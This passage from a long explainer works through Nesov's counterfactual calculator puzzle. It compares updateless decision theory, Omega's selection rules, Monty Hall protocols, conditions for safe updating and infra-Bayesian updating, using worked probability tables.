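| **If Q is Odd** | 1 | 99 |

The argument for "even" uses only the posterior, which is 0.99 for Even and 0.01 for Odd. This is equivalent to counting the occasions on which Omega asks, and "even" is true on 99 of the 100 in the left-hand column. That is the right count for the agent's own sheet, because each occasion has one such sheet, but it is the wrong count for the other sheet. If Q is Even, the agents on 99 occasions are all giving a command about the same sheet, while if Q is Odd, the agent on one occasion is giving a command about 99 sheets.

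FAWS saw that the number of worlds affected matters, and used the *posterior times the share of worlds affected*. There is a 99% chance that the command affects 1% of worlds, and a 1% chance that it affects 99% of them:

- for "even": 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099
- for "odd": 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

This is an exact tie. FAWS broke it in favour of "odd", preferring to be wrong in a few worlds over an equally small chance of being wrong in all of them. Nesov replied that attitudes to risk couldn't settle the question. Another commenter got the same numbers by imagining that the agent runs the calculator again. There is a 0.99% chance that the first reading was right and the second run wrongly shows "odd", and the same chance that the first reading was wrong and the second run rightly shows "odd".

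That is a correct calculation about two runs, but on Nesov's test each world has only one. In terms of the table, FAWS's method multiplies the columns: 99 × 1 for "even" and 1 × 99 for "odd". The one sheet that "even" would put right gets counted 99 times, once for every occasion on which Omega asks about it. (There is a different rule for Omega's visits under which FAWS's tie is correct.)

UDT weights each answer by the prior times the share of worlds affected, which gives 0.5 × 0.01 for "even" and 0.5 × 0.99 for "odd". Each sheet counts once, and "even" is right on one of the 100 sheets in the right-hand column, while "odd" is right on the other 99.

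One commenter offered the intuition that the command only matters where the calculator shows "odd", which is 99 times as likely if Q is Odd as if Q is Even. The commenter concluded that hearing "even" is therefore evidence for Odd, which goes too far. The reading "even" is still evidence for Even, and an agent that commands "odd" can agree. It chooses "odd" because Q is Odd in nearly all the cases where that command has an effect.

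FAWS's tie might look like a coincidence of the numbers in the puzzle, or like a compromise between the two sides, but it follows from the formula. Let p again be the prior probability of Even and r the reliability of the calculator. After the agent sees "even", the posteriors are

P(Even after "even") = pr / Z

P(Odd after "even") = (1 − p)(1 − r) / Z

where Z = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), the total probability of an "even" reading. The share of worlds with an "odd" display is 1 − r if Q is Even and r if Q is Odd. Multiplying each posterior by its share gives

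weight for "even" = pr(1 − r) / Z

weight for "odd" = (1 − p)(1 − r)r / Z

Both weights contain the factor r(1 − r)/Z. As long as the calculator is neither always right nor always wrong, this factor is greater than zero and we can divide it out. What remains is

p against 1 − p

The calculator has dropped out completely. An agent that weighs the commands in this way will give Omega the answer it would have guessed before typing anything in, however good the calculator is. The puzzle starts at 50/50, so the result is a tie, but any other prior gives a definite answer, and it can be a poor one. With r at 0.99, the three methods compare like this:

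| Prior p | Posterior alone | Posterior × share (after dividing out the common factor) | Prior × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.977 to 0.023: "even" | 0.3 to 0.7: "odd" | 0.003 to 0.693: "odd" |
| 0.5 | 0.99 to 0.01: "even" | 0.5 to 0.5: tie | 0.005 to 0.495: "odd" |
| 0.6 | 0.993 to 0.007: "even" | 0.6 to 0.4: "even" | 0.006 to 0.396: "odd" |
| 0.995 | 0.99995 to 0.00005: "even" | 0.995 to 0.005: "even" | 0.00995 to 0.00495: "even" |

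The row for 0.6 is the awkward one for FAWS's method. Because the agent initially leaned slightly towards Even, it tells Omega to overwrite the answers of a calculator that is right 99% of the time. Over many tests, it would get 60% of its sheets right instead of the 99% it could have had.

### Two agents who overrule each other

Shokwave had another argument against "even", which needs hardly any arithmetic. Tell the story twice, with the same answer in the safe both times.

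In the first version, the calculator shows "even", and Omega asks what to write where it shows "odd". The agent reasons that Q is probably Even and that the other calculator is probably wrong, so it says "even". In the second version, the two results are swapped, and the same reasoning leads the agent to say "odd".

The agent who saw "even" and the agent who saw "odd" are each other's counterfactuals, and each tells Omega to write its own answer on the other's sheet. If Omega does both, every sheet gets the opposite of what its own calculator showed, so it is right only when that calculator was wrong. With a 99% reliable calculator, only 1% of the sheets are right. If each agent had told Omega to write what the other's calculator showed, 99% would have been right.

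FAWS accepted that the problem is symmetrical but denied that this changed anything. You can copy the whole problem with the parities swapped and give the original and the copy equal weight, and Q will still be the same in the world where the agent decides and in the worlds its decision affects. That is true, but it doesn't change the 1%.

A better reply is that people with different evidence would often overrule each other if they could. Two doctors who have seen different test results may each want to cross out the other's prescription, and neither is reasoning badly. But the doctors are two people, and neither chose how the other would respond to a test result. Shokwave's agent is one agent that decides the same way in both stories, so whatever rule it follows in one it also follows in the other. If it thought about the rule before using the calculator, it would see that overruling the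 other side gets 1% and leaving the other side alone gets 99%.

The mirrored version also gives the agent a selfish reason to say "odd". One commenter worked this out using timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of every computation that matches its own. If the agent who saw "even" commands "odd" for the other sheet, then its counterpart, which reasons the same way with the parities swapped, commands "even" for this one, as the agent wants. In Nesov's problem, no counterpart controls the agent's sheet. Commanding "even" therefore has no effect on that sheet, and all the damage is in worlds where the display read "odd".

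## Does the answer depend on how Omega chooses whom to ask?

The calculations so far have mostly used the *selection rule* that Nesov intended, under which Omega asks its question wherever the display reads "even" and writes on the sheet wherever it reads "odd". Several readers thought he had left the rule out and that the puzzle had no answer without one. They had a point, because other rules are easy to invent, and under some of them the agent should command "even".

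### Did Omega go looking for an "odd" display?

Nesov asked why observational knowledge works in one's own possible worlds but not in counterfactual ones. The commenter wedrifid replied that it fails in *this* counterfactual because the agent doesn't know how Omega selected it. The 99% figure is how often the calculator is right in ordinary use, and it may not apply to a case that someone deliberately selected. Another reader similarly objected that the agent's own world came up at random, while Omega chose the other one because it had the opposite answer.

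This worry is also familiar outside decision theory. If you stop a stranger outside a restaurant and they complain about the food, their complaint is some evidence that the food is bad. It would be very weak evidence if the owner of the restaurant next door had brought that customer to you, because nearly every restaurant has some unhappy customers.

The blogger Scott Alexander posed the question with simpler arithmetic. Suppose you believe that 2 + 2 = 4, allowing for a negligible chance that somebody has tricked you. Omega tells you that in an alternate reality you believe, just as firmly, that 2 + 2 = 3. To decide whether this should weaken your confidence, Alexander would first ask Omega what rules it was following. If Omega visits you in every reality and always describes one where you believe something different, you would hear about a disagreement whatever the truth was.

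The first of Nesov's two replies was that the command covers a whole event, so there is no single "odd" world for Omega to have picked.

His second reply was that readers should treat any detail he left out as unrelated to Q. For example, suppose Omega writes only on Tuesdays. Tuesdays are equally common whether Q is Even or Odd, so the two probabilities for an "odd" display, 0.005 and 0.495, are both divided by seven and stay in the ratio 1 to 99.

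That is a sensible convention for a thought experiment, but it does matter. Shokwave, who argued for "odd", had set aside the question of whether Omega went looking for a world with a wrong calculator. Suppose it did. Omega still asks wherever the display reads "even", but it writes only on those "odd" sheets where the calculator slipped, and leaves the rest as they are. The agent writes "even" on its own sheet as usual, and the scores are:

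- command "even": 0.495 + 0.005 + 0.495 = 0.995
- command "odd": 0.495 + 0 + 0.495 = 0.99

Now "even" is better, because Q is Even on every sheet that Omega touches. The agent has the same evidence as before, since it sees the same display and Omega was certain to ask, so it is still 99% sure that Q is Even. The only difference is which sheets the command affects.

### Each side commands the other's sheet

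A commenter called prase assumed that Omega treats the two displays alike, so that whatever the display shows, Omega asks what to write on the sheet in the opposite case, and the answer is final.

Since both sides now give commands, "even" and "odd" no longer describe a complete policy. Here, an agent *imposes* its reading if it commands the answer on its own display, and *leaves the other sheet alone* if it commands whatever the other display shows. In Nesov's problem, imposing means commanding "even" and leaving the other sheet alone means commanding "odd".

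In prase's version there are four policies:

- **Always impose.** The two sides overrule each other, as in Shokwave's mirrored story: 0.01.
- **Always leave alone.** Every sheet keeps its own calculator's reading: 0.99.
- **Command "even" whatever the display shows.** Every sheet reads "even": 0.50.
- **Command "odd" whatever the display shows.** Every sheet reads "odd": 0.50.

The agent who has seen "even" doesn't need to know what it would have said after "odd". If it would have left the other sheet alone, commanding "odd" rather than "even" raises the score from 0.50 to 0.99. If it would have imposed "odd" on that sheet, the score rises from 0.01 to 0.50. The gain is 0.49 in both cases, the same as under Nesov's rule, because the command given after "even" affects the same sheets.

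When Nesov explained that only the "even" side gives a command in his problem, prase tried four policies again, got 0.5 for each, and asked whether any policy could do better. UDT's policy gets 0.99.

### Omega visits a single world

FAWS assumes a different rule, in which Omega asks in only some of the worlds where it could. Suppose 100 worlds share one formula, and the calculator is right in 99 of them and wrong in one. Omega asks its question in just one of the 100, and the command then applies to every world with the opposite display.

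Suppose first that Omega visits only worlds where the calculator worked. If Q is Even, Omega appears in one of the 99 "even" worlds, and an agent that imposes its reading corrects the one wrong sheet. If Q is Odd, the same happens with the parities swapped. Imposing therefore scores 1.00, compared with 0.99 for leaving the sheet alone. For an agent that knows this rule, seeing Omega also proves that its reading is right.

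Now let Omega visit a world with a working calculator with probability q, and the world with the faulty one otherwise. Imposing makes all 100 sheets right with probability q and all 100 wrong with probability 1 − q, so on average it scores q. Leaving alone scores 0.99 whichever world Omega visits. The agent should therefore impose only if

q > 0.99

With a 50/50 prior, q is also how sure a visited agent should be of its own reading. Take q = 0.9. An agent who sees "even" and meets Omega is 90% sure that Q is Even, and writes "even" on its own sheet. It should still leave the other sheets alone. Imposing has a 90% chance of correcting one sheet and a 10% chance of spoiling 99:

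- expected number of sheets corrected: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- expected number of sheets spoiled: 0.1 × 99 = 9.9

When q is 0, Omega visits only the world where the calculator failed. The agent should then write the opposite of its reading, even on its own sheet. This was the only case in which prase thought departing from the calculator would make sense, and then "for trivial reasons".

FAWS's Omega picks the world at random. Since 99 of the 100 calculators work, q is exactly 0.99, and imposing and leaving alone tie.

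This accounts for much of the long argument between FAWS and Nesov. With a right answer worth 100 points, FAWS calculated that both policies were worth 99, while Nesov calculated that imposing was worth only 50. Nesov asked where FAWS's formula contained the probability of Omega appearing on one side or the other. FAWS replied that the formula already included it as the chance that the calculator in the visited world shows "even" or "odd". FAWS also granted that 50 would be correct if Omega could sometimes skip the visit and predict what the agent would have said.

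That is close to what Nesov's Omega does, and each calculation is right for its own Omega's rule. Suppose Q is Odd, so that 99 displays read "odd" and one reads "even". Nesov's Omega always writes on all 99 "odd" sheets, using the answer the agent would give after seeing "even". FAWS's Omega can spoil those 99 sheets only if it visits the single "even" world, which it does one time in 100.

A random visit also justifies FAWS's way of weighing the commands, the posterior times the share of worlds affected. Only one agent gives a command, so each sheet counts once. Even at p = 0.6, where the method gave poor advice under Nesov's rule, its advice to command "even" in every case is now correct, though hardly worth the trouble:

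0.6 × 0.9999 + 0.4 × 0.9801 ≈ 0.992

Leaving alone scores 0.99, so the agent gains about two sheets in a thousand. (If Q is Even, the policy fails only on the visited sheet, when that is the faulty one, which gives 0.9999. If Q is Odd, it spoils everything one time in 100 and otherwise leaves 99 sheets right, which gives 0.9801.)

In the 50/50 case, the two policies have the same average but very different spreads. Leaving alone always gets exactly 99 of 100 sheets right, while imposing gets all 100 right 99% of the time and none right 1% of the time. FAWS broke the tie in favour of leaving alone because of this difference. Someone who needed all 100 sheets to be right, and got nothing for 99, should impose, because leaving alone never achieves that. An agent that only counts correct sheets has no reason to prefer either policy.

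### Omega reports a second run

Under all the rules so far, the agent already knew that some worlds have "odd" displays. But Omega might simply have typed Q into the calculator a second time, intending to report whatever it displayed, and got "odd".

The agent now has two equally reliable readings that conflict, so the probability of Even falls from 0.99 to 0.5. AlexMennen, another commenter, pointed out that this affects the agent's own sheet too, since it no longer matters whether the agent writes "even" or "odd" there. The arithmetic is the same if Omega samples another world at random and reports its display.

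One reader pointed out that Omega's statement gives you no new information if Omega was always going to contradict the calculator. But if Omega used its own calculator and would have reported the result either way, a report of "odd" moves the probabilities of even and odd to 50% each. The report matters because it was unlikely, since after one "even", a second run shows "even" again about 98% of the time.

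With any other prior, two conflicting readings cancel in the same way and put the agent back where it started.

### What the agent believes and what its command reaches

The table below compares the rules, assuming a 50/50 prior and a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The second column gives the agent's confidence in its own reading after Omega speaks.

| What Omega does | Confidence | Score for imposing | Score for leaving alone | Better |
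|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks on "even", writes on every "odd" sheet (Nesov) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Leave alone |
| Asks on "even", writes only on "odd" sheets where the calculator slipped | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 | Impose |
| Asks both sides about each other's sheets (prase) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Leave alone |
| Visits one world where the calculator worked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | Impose |
| Visits a working calculator with probability q | q | q | 0.99 | Impose if q > 0.99 |
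| Visits one world at random (FAWS) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Tie |
| Reports a second run, which showed "odd" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |

(The last row covers only the cases where the two runs disagree. If the agent imposes, both sheets are right or both are wrong. If it leaves alone, exactly one is right.)

Four of the rules leave the agent 99% sure of its reading, yet those four produce all three verdicts: impose, leave alone and tie. To choose a command for the other sheet, an agent that is 99% sure that Q is Even must also know where the command will go.

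A second run, or a habit of visiting only certain calculators, changes what the agent should believe, so the agent would want different odds for a bet about the answer on its own sheet. Other differences in the rules change only which command it should give. The agent would accept exactly the same bets about Q on its own sheet under Nesov's rule and under the version where Omega writes only on faulty "odd" sheets, but it should give opposite commands.

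Some of the confusion under Nesov's post came from commenters who settled what to believe without considering what to do. In an early comment, prase saw no reason why Omega should be more likely to appear for an Even formula than for an Odd one, treated its appearance as no evidence of anything, and concluded that the other sheet should say "even" with 99% confidence. A second commenter agreed that the question was evidence only that "Omega is a jerk". This is correct as a claim about belief under Nesov's rule, but it leaves out the 99 sheets that the command will spoil if the belief is wrong.

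### Monty Hall and the need for a protocol

If we consider only what you should believe, the objection that wedrifid and Alexander raised is an instance of a problem statisticians know well. The standard example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host opens door 3, shows you a goat, and offers to let you switch to door 2. The puzzle is whether you should switch.

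It is tempting to say that the goat has ruled out door 3 and left the other two at 1/2 each. Whether that is right depends on how the host chose a door. Compare a host who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, picking at random when he has a choice, with one who opens door 2 or door 3 blindly and happens to find a goat:

| Where the car is | Chance of a goat at door 3, host who knows | Chance of a goat at door 3, host who guesses |
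|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Door 1, given the goat** | **1/3** | **1/2** |

You should switch if the host knows where the car is, but switching makes no difference if the host is guessing, even though you see the same goat behind the same door. The host who knows resembles an Omega that was always going to contradict the calculator. You were sure to see a goat, so your confidence in door 1 stays at 1/3. The host who guesses resembles the second run, which could have come out either way.

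In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Grünwald and Halpern worked out when people can ignore the host's method. They call the three positions of the car the naive space. The sophisticated space also includes what the host would do in each position, which they call his protocol. Conditioning in the naive space gives the right answer exactly when the host is equally likely to give you a piece of information in every position of the car consistent with it. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random" (CAR). The host who knows where the car is violates it, because he opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1 and every time if it is behind door 2.

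No change to his habits would fully fix this as long as he never reveals the car. If he always opened door 3 when the car was behind door 1, the naive answer of 1/2 would be right after he opened door 3. But if he opened door 2, you would know the car was behind door 3, and the naive answer would be wrong. Grünwald and Halpern show that CAR holds for every protocol only if the pieces of information you might receive never overlap.

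A calculator display meets that requirement because it reads either "even" or "odd", so the agent can safely read it and move to 99%. Omega's arrival is further information, for which the agent has to check the condition. If the display reads "even", either Q is Even and the calculator worked, or Q is Odd and the calculator made an error. Nesov's Omega is certain to ask in both cases, so the condition holds and 99% stays correct. An Omega that visits only when the calculator worked may ask in the first case but never in the second, so the condition fails and the agent should move to 100%.

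wedrifid was right that weighing evidence requires knowing something about the procedure that produced it, but this doesn't explain why "odd" wins in Nesov's problem. Coarsening at random (CAR) is a test of beliefs, and the agent's belief passes it. People who answer "even" haven't made the Monty Hall mistake, and learning about protocols won't change their minds.

### When the agent does not know the rule

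In real life the protocol is often unavailable. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) restated his 1985 argument that updating on information is legitimate only if a protocol had already singled it out as something you might learn. He pictures a protocol as a branching tree, with a fork for each observation. With three yes-or-no observations, the tree has 8 paths and 256 sets of paths, but by his count only 7 points at which you could have learned something. The other sets are events with well-defined probabilities, but you will never be in a position to update on them.

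Bayesians, who represent all their uncertainty with probabilities, usually reply that people should condition on everything they learn, including the fact that they learned it. Shafer answers that this requires a model of how all their information might arrive, which people often cannot provide. His view fits wedrifid's complaint closely, because the agent has a good model of the calculator but none of Omega.

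Another commenter objected that if Omega held a gun to your head and demanded an answer in ten seconds, you couldn't refuse to assign probabilities just because nobody had told you its motives. AlexMennen agreed that an agent who doesn't know Omega's rule will have some probability distribution over the possible rules, but wanted that distribution stated explicitly. In AlexMennen's example, the agent thinks it equally likely that Omega always describes the opposite reading or that it reports an independent second run. If Omega then describes an "odd" display, AlexMennen concluded, the agent should be 99% sure that Omega always describes the opposite reading.

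That is slightly inaccurate. An Omega that always contradicts what the agent saw will say "odd" after the agent has seen "even". If a second run disagrees with the first, either the first was right and the second wrong, or the reverse.

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198

AlexMennen seems to have used 0.01, which is the chance of an "odd" reading if Q is definitely Even. With the right figure, the probability that Omega always contradicts is

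1 / (1 + 0.0198) ≈ 0.98

and the probability of an independent run is about 0.02. The agent's confidence in Even is then

0.98058 × 0.99 + 0.01942 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9805

where AlexMennen had 0.9851. The correction is small, and the reasoning behind the calculation is sound. The starting weights matter more. An agent that was 90% sure of an independent run would still come round to thinking that Omega always contradicts, with a probability of about 0.85, and would be about 92% sure of Even.

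With this, the agent can decide what to write on its own sheet. Choosing the command for the other sheet is harder, because the agent may not know which sheets Omega writes on. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) addresses the related problem of what to believe when you don't know how somebody selected your information, and proposes update rules for it. In one of its examples, somebody tells you either that a number from 1 to 6 is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the number is 3 or 4, both reports are true and the speaker has to choose. Suppose the number comes from a fair die and you hear the first report. The naive probability of 3 or 4 is 1/2, but if the speaker chooses by tossing a coin it is 1/3, and if the speaker never gives the first report when there is a choice, it is 0. If you don't know how the speaker chooses, you can only say that the probability is between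 0 and 1/2.

The calculator agent is in a better position because it doesn't need to know which rule Omega follows. If it always leaves the other sheet alone, every sheet ends up with what its own calculator showed, wherever Omega goes and whomever it asks. Before any readings are in, that policy scores 0.99 under every rule in the table. Imposing can score anywhere from 0 to 1, so it can gain at most 0.01 over leaving alone and can lose as much as 0.99.

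The agent can therefore justify "even" only if it has good reason to believe that Omega follows one of the few rules that favour that answer. Suppose it thinks that Omega either follows Nesov's rule or visits only working calculators, and gives the second a prior probability of x. Imposing then scores 0.50(1 − x) + 1.00x, which exceeds 0.99 only when x is above 0.98.

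## When is it safe simply to act on what one has seen?

In most decisions, it is safe simply to act on what one has seen. Someone who hears a forecast of rain can take an umbrella without considering worlds where the forecast was dry, because taking it has no effect in those worlds. UDT gives the same advice after a longer calculation, as it did for the next ball from Dai's urn.

### A condition for safe updating

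Let w be a possible world, P(w) its prior probability, and o(w) what the agent observes in it. If the agent follows policy f, its action in that world is f(o(w)). Updating is safe if the payoff in each world depends on the policy only through that one action:

U(w, f) = u(w, f(o(w)))

What the agent observes must not depend on the policy either. (A government's policy on ransoms fails here, since its willingness to pay may affect whether anyone takes a hostage.)

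The expected utility of a policy is then the sum, over all worlds, of P(w) × u(w, f(o(w))). The proof takes four steps:

1. Sort the worlds by observation. In every world where the agent observes o, the policy prescribes the same action, f(o). Together these worlds contribute the sum of P(w) × u(w, f(o)).
2. The total therefore has one term per observation, and f(o) appears only in the term for o.
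3. A policy can combine any action for one observation with any action for another. Choosing the best action in each term separately therefore gives the best total.
4. Within a term, P(w) equals P(o) × P(w | o), where P(w | o) is the posterior probability of w. The factor P(o) multiplies the score of every action equally, so it cannot change which is best. The agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior, which is what an agent that updates does anyway.

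In a test without Omega, the total has two terms, one for each possible display reading. When the display reads "even", writing "even" contributes 0.495 and writing "odd" contributes 0.005. When it reads "odd", the figures swap. Copying the display gives the larger contribution in both cases, for a total of 0.99.

In Nesov's problem, the agent's own sheet meets the condition. It exists where the display reads "even", and its score depends on what the policy prescribes for "even". The other sheet exists where the display reads "odd", but its score also depends on what the policy prescribes for "even". Step 2 fails because f("even") appears in both terms. An agent that maximizes only the "even" term ignores the "odd" worlds, where its command changes the total by 0.49.

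### Where the action takes effect

The proof can be repaired by sorting the worlds differently. The agent makes two choices after seeing "even": an answer for its own sheet and a command for the other. Worlds with an "even" display depend only on the answer, and worlds with an "odd" display depend only on the command. Sorted this way, the total has one term for each choice, and steps 3 and 4 go through as before. For the command, the relevant probability is

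P(Odd | the display reads "odd") = 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99

The agent should condition on the event in which an action takes effect, even if it chooses the action in a different event. In the umbrella example, these are the same event, so nobody needs to distinguish them. In a comment under Nesov's post, Will Sawin made the essential point that the decision matters only where the display reads "odd".

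The same method reproduces the verdicts for Omega's other selection rules. For each rule, find the cases in which a command given after "even" reaches a sheet, and compare the prior weight of Even and Odd within them. (Where Omega visits one world out of 100, the weights are for a sheet picked at random from the 100.)

| Omega's rule | Where the command takes effect | Weight of Even | Weight of Odd | Better command |
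|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks on "even", writes on every "odd" sheet | Display reads "odd" | 0.005 | 0.495 | "odd" |
| Asks on "even", writes only on faulty "odd" sheets | Display reads "odd" by mistake | 0.005 | 0 | "even" |
| Visits one world where the calculator worked | Visited display reads "even", the sheet's display reads "odd" | 0.005 | 0 | "even" |
| Visits one world at random | Visited display reads "even", the sheet's display reads "odd" | 0.00495 | 0.00495 | Tie |

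The last row is FAWS's tie, where each weight is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01.

Sometimes a decision also affects what happens in the case the agent did not observe. In counterfactual mugging, as *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* presents it, Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Whether the agent pays on heads affects its payoff in both cases, so it should still weigh them equally after seeing heads. Paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0.

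If a payoff depends on two choices jointly, no way of sorting the worlds helps. In Dai's game with two copies, each copy gets $10 only if they choose different letters. The value of a letter therefore depends on what the other copy chooses, so the agent has to compare whole policies.

### The urn

FAWS thought that Nesov was misusing UDT. Nesov had said that the problem fixes the observation as "even", so the agent only has to choose what goes on each sheet. FAWS replied that anyone can make an updateless analysis go wrong by writing an observation into the problem and then failing to update on it. For an ideal updateless agent, every memory and observation belongs to the variable input X, and none is fixed.

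In an example from FAWS, an urn contains either 90% red balls and 10% blue, or the reverse, with equal probability. You draw a red ball and put it back. You will now draw again, gaining 1 point if the colour matches and losing 2 if it does not. What is the second draw worth?

After the red ball, the urn is mostly red with probability 0.9. The chance of a second red ball is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

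and the draw is worth 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46 points.

Suppose you treat the red draw as given but do not update on it. You set the payoffs to +1 for red and −2 for blue, because the first ball was red, but you still think the two urns are equally likely. Red and blue then each have a probability of 0.5, and the next draw seems to be worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If you were free to decline it, you would turn down a good bet.

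The mistake is to use the first ball to set the payoffs and then ignore it when setting the probabilities. UDT avoids this by keeping the first ball in the joint probabilities:

| First ball | Second ball | Joint probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 0.41 | +1 |
| Red | Blue | 0.09 | −2 |
| Blue | Blue | 0.41 | +1 |
| Blue | Red | 0.09 | −2 |

A policy of drawing again whatever the first ball's colour scores 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.46. If the agent draws again only after red, the first two rows contribute 0.41 − 0.18 = 0.23, which is half of 0.46 because the first ball is red half the time. Either way, the agent should draw. The urn meets the separability condition, so an agent that updates and one that doesn't must make the same choice.

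Nesov answered in general terms and put off considering the urn example. He said that not updating never leads to errors, but that treating something as fixed when it isn't can. UDT is meant to correct the opposite mistake, which is to control something and "update it away".

Whether Nesov made the urn mistake depends on Omega's rule. Under Nesov's own rule, he didn't. He calculated the 0.50 for "even" from the joint probabilities of parity and display, including both displays, and the agent's command after "even" does go on every "odd" sheet. Under FAWS's rule, an agent in an "odd" world might get the visit instead. Someone who imposes their reading would then command "odd". A calculation that has them command "even" regardless describes a different policy, so FAWS's complaint would be justified.

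### Drawing the boundary

Nesov conceded that holding an observation fixed was, strictly speaking, a misapplication of UDT, but he thought some version of it was unavoidable. Without restricting attention to a particular situation, one would have to answer every thought experiment by computing expected utility over all possible thought experiments. To apply UDT at all, one has to stipulate a *boundary event* that contains the relevant possibilities and compute expected utility inside it. He pointed out that FAWS had done this too, one step earlier, by letting the display vary while holding the rest of the story fixed, even though the agent had also learned the rest by observation.

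FAWS agreed that a boundary is necessary, but insisted on an ordinary update for everything the agent holds fixed. It suggested two criteria for deciding what the agent may hold fixed.

The first criterion concerns the agent's input, X. If some part of X is the same every time the agent's algorithm runs, the agent can update on that part in the usual way and be updateless about the rest. This fails under Nesov's rule because a predictor can run the algorithm on an observation that nobody in the predictor's world has made. In the world program for his problem, the algorithm runs only on the input "even", including inside Omega's predictor in worlds where the display reads "odd". The criterion would therefore let the agent update on "even" and ignore the other sheet.

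The second criterion lets the agent update on a fact if its decision will never have consequences anywhere that fact is false. FAWS considered this the more dangerous of the two, but it gives the right answer here. The algebra is brief. Let B be an event, and suppose that all the policies under comparison do equally well in each world outside it. Then

EU(f) = P(B) × (expected utility of f given B) + a constant

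P(B) and the constant are the same for every policy, so the agent can condition on B and leave everything else out. It can let B be the worlds where the display reads "even" when choosing an answer for its own sheet, and the worlds where it reads "odd" when choosing the command. To make both choices in one calculation, it has to include both sets of worlds in B.

The prior of 0.5 in Nesov's problem is already a posterior in this sense, because the agent has updated on the facts that it is taking a test, that Q is on the test and that the calculator is reliable. These updates are harmless as long as Omega writes only on sheets in worlds where those facts are true. If Omega also wrote on sheets in worlds where the agent had bought a worse calculator, the agent would have to widen the boundary to include those worlds.

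Nesov's remark doesn't settle what an agent should do if it never held the wider prior. *Lucky Omega Problem* describes such an agent. A programmer submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Omega picks the opponent at random from an enormous set of programs and tells the submitted program whether the two have identical source code. The opponent always gets the answer "yes", whether or not it is true. The programmer cares only about the submitted program's result.

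Before the draw, the programmer's best entry is a program that always defects. Suppose the programmer has instead sent a general-purpose agent, and the agent receives "yes", which was extremely unlikely. If the opponent is identical to the agent, it will do whatever the agent does, so the agent now has a reason to cooperate.

One commenter argued that decision theory doesn't settle which distribution this agent should use, and that the choice is "totally up for grabs". The agent came into existence with "yes" in its input, so it was never uncertain about it, but its programmer was uncertain and would have preferred an agent that defects. The commenter leaned towards updating, but said they would probably pay in a counterfactual mugging that replaced the coin with a sufficiently complex mathematical statement, because they identified strongly with their past self, who had not yet known the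 answer. The agent with the calculator also has such a past self, since it was at 50/50 until it read the display.

### Keeping an account of the other branch

An agent can also update on "even" and carry forward a record of what each command is worth elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing a theory that keeps such records, called infra-Bayesianism, since 2020. (Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Filan (2021) interviewed her about it. Appel posts as Diffractor.)

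The broader problem is that an agent is part of the world and much simpler than it, so none of its hypotheses can describe the world completely. The agent may still know something partial, such as that every other bit in a sequence is 0. A partial hypothesis allows a set of environments, and the agent has no probabilities for choosing among them, so it picks the policy whose worst-case performance across the set is best.

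Ordinary updating can fail under this rule even if no choice affects another branch. The proof above added up the contributions of different worlds, and a worst case is not a sum. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, give an example with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails", in one of two environments:

- **COPY:** The agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
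- **REVERSE HEADS:** If the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If it lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" on tails is clearly right, since it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin lands heads and the agent considers only that branch, "heads" and "tails" each get 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The worst case is 0 for both, so the agent has no preference.

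Before the toss it did have one. What it would earn if the coin landed tails is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those amounts included, the choice on heads looks like this:

| Environment | Earned on tails | Total if it says "heads" on heads | Total if it says "tails" on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
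| **Worst case** | | **0.25** | **0.50** |

The agent should say "tails". To reach that answer after seeing heads, it has to remember the amounts in the second column. An infra-Bayesian update therefore keeps, for each environment, both the weights of the possibilities that are still open and the expected utility from the branches the observation ruled out. With a single environment, that expected utility would be the same whether the agent said "heads" or "tails" and could be dropped, which is why ordinary Bayesians never need it.

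The calculator agent needs something more. In the coin example, the amount earned on tails is already settled when the agent chooses what to say on heads. In Nesov's problem, the amount earned on the "odd" side depends on Omega's prediction of the agent's command. We can represent this with two environments, one for each prediction. After the agent sees "even" and writes "even" on its own sheet, its accounts are:

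| Omega's prediction | From the own sheet | From the other sheet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "even" | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| "odd" | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The agent has updated. If it rescales the probabilities of the possibilities still open, it gets the usual 99% for Even, and each environment needs only one number to represent all the worlds where the display reads "odd".

But the worst case could still pair the command "odd" with the prediction "even", though Omega doesn't make mistakes. Diffractor and Vanessa rule this out with what they call the Nirvana trick, which gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever does something other than what the environment predicted. The worst case then never includes a false prediction, so commanding "even" is worth 0.50 and commanding "odd" is worth 0.99, the same values as in UDT.

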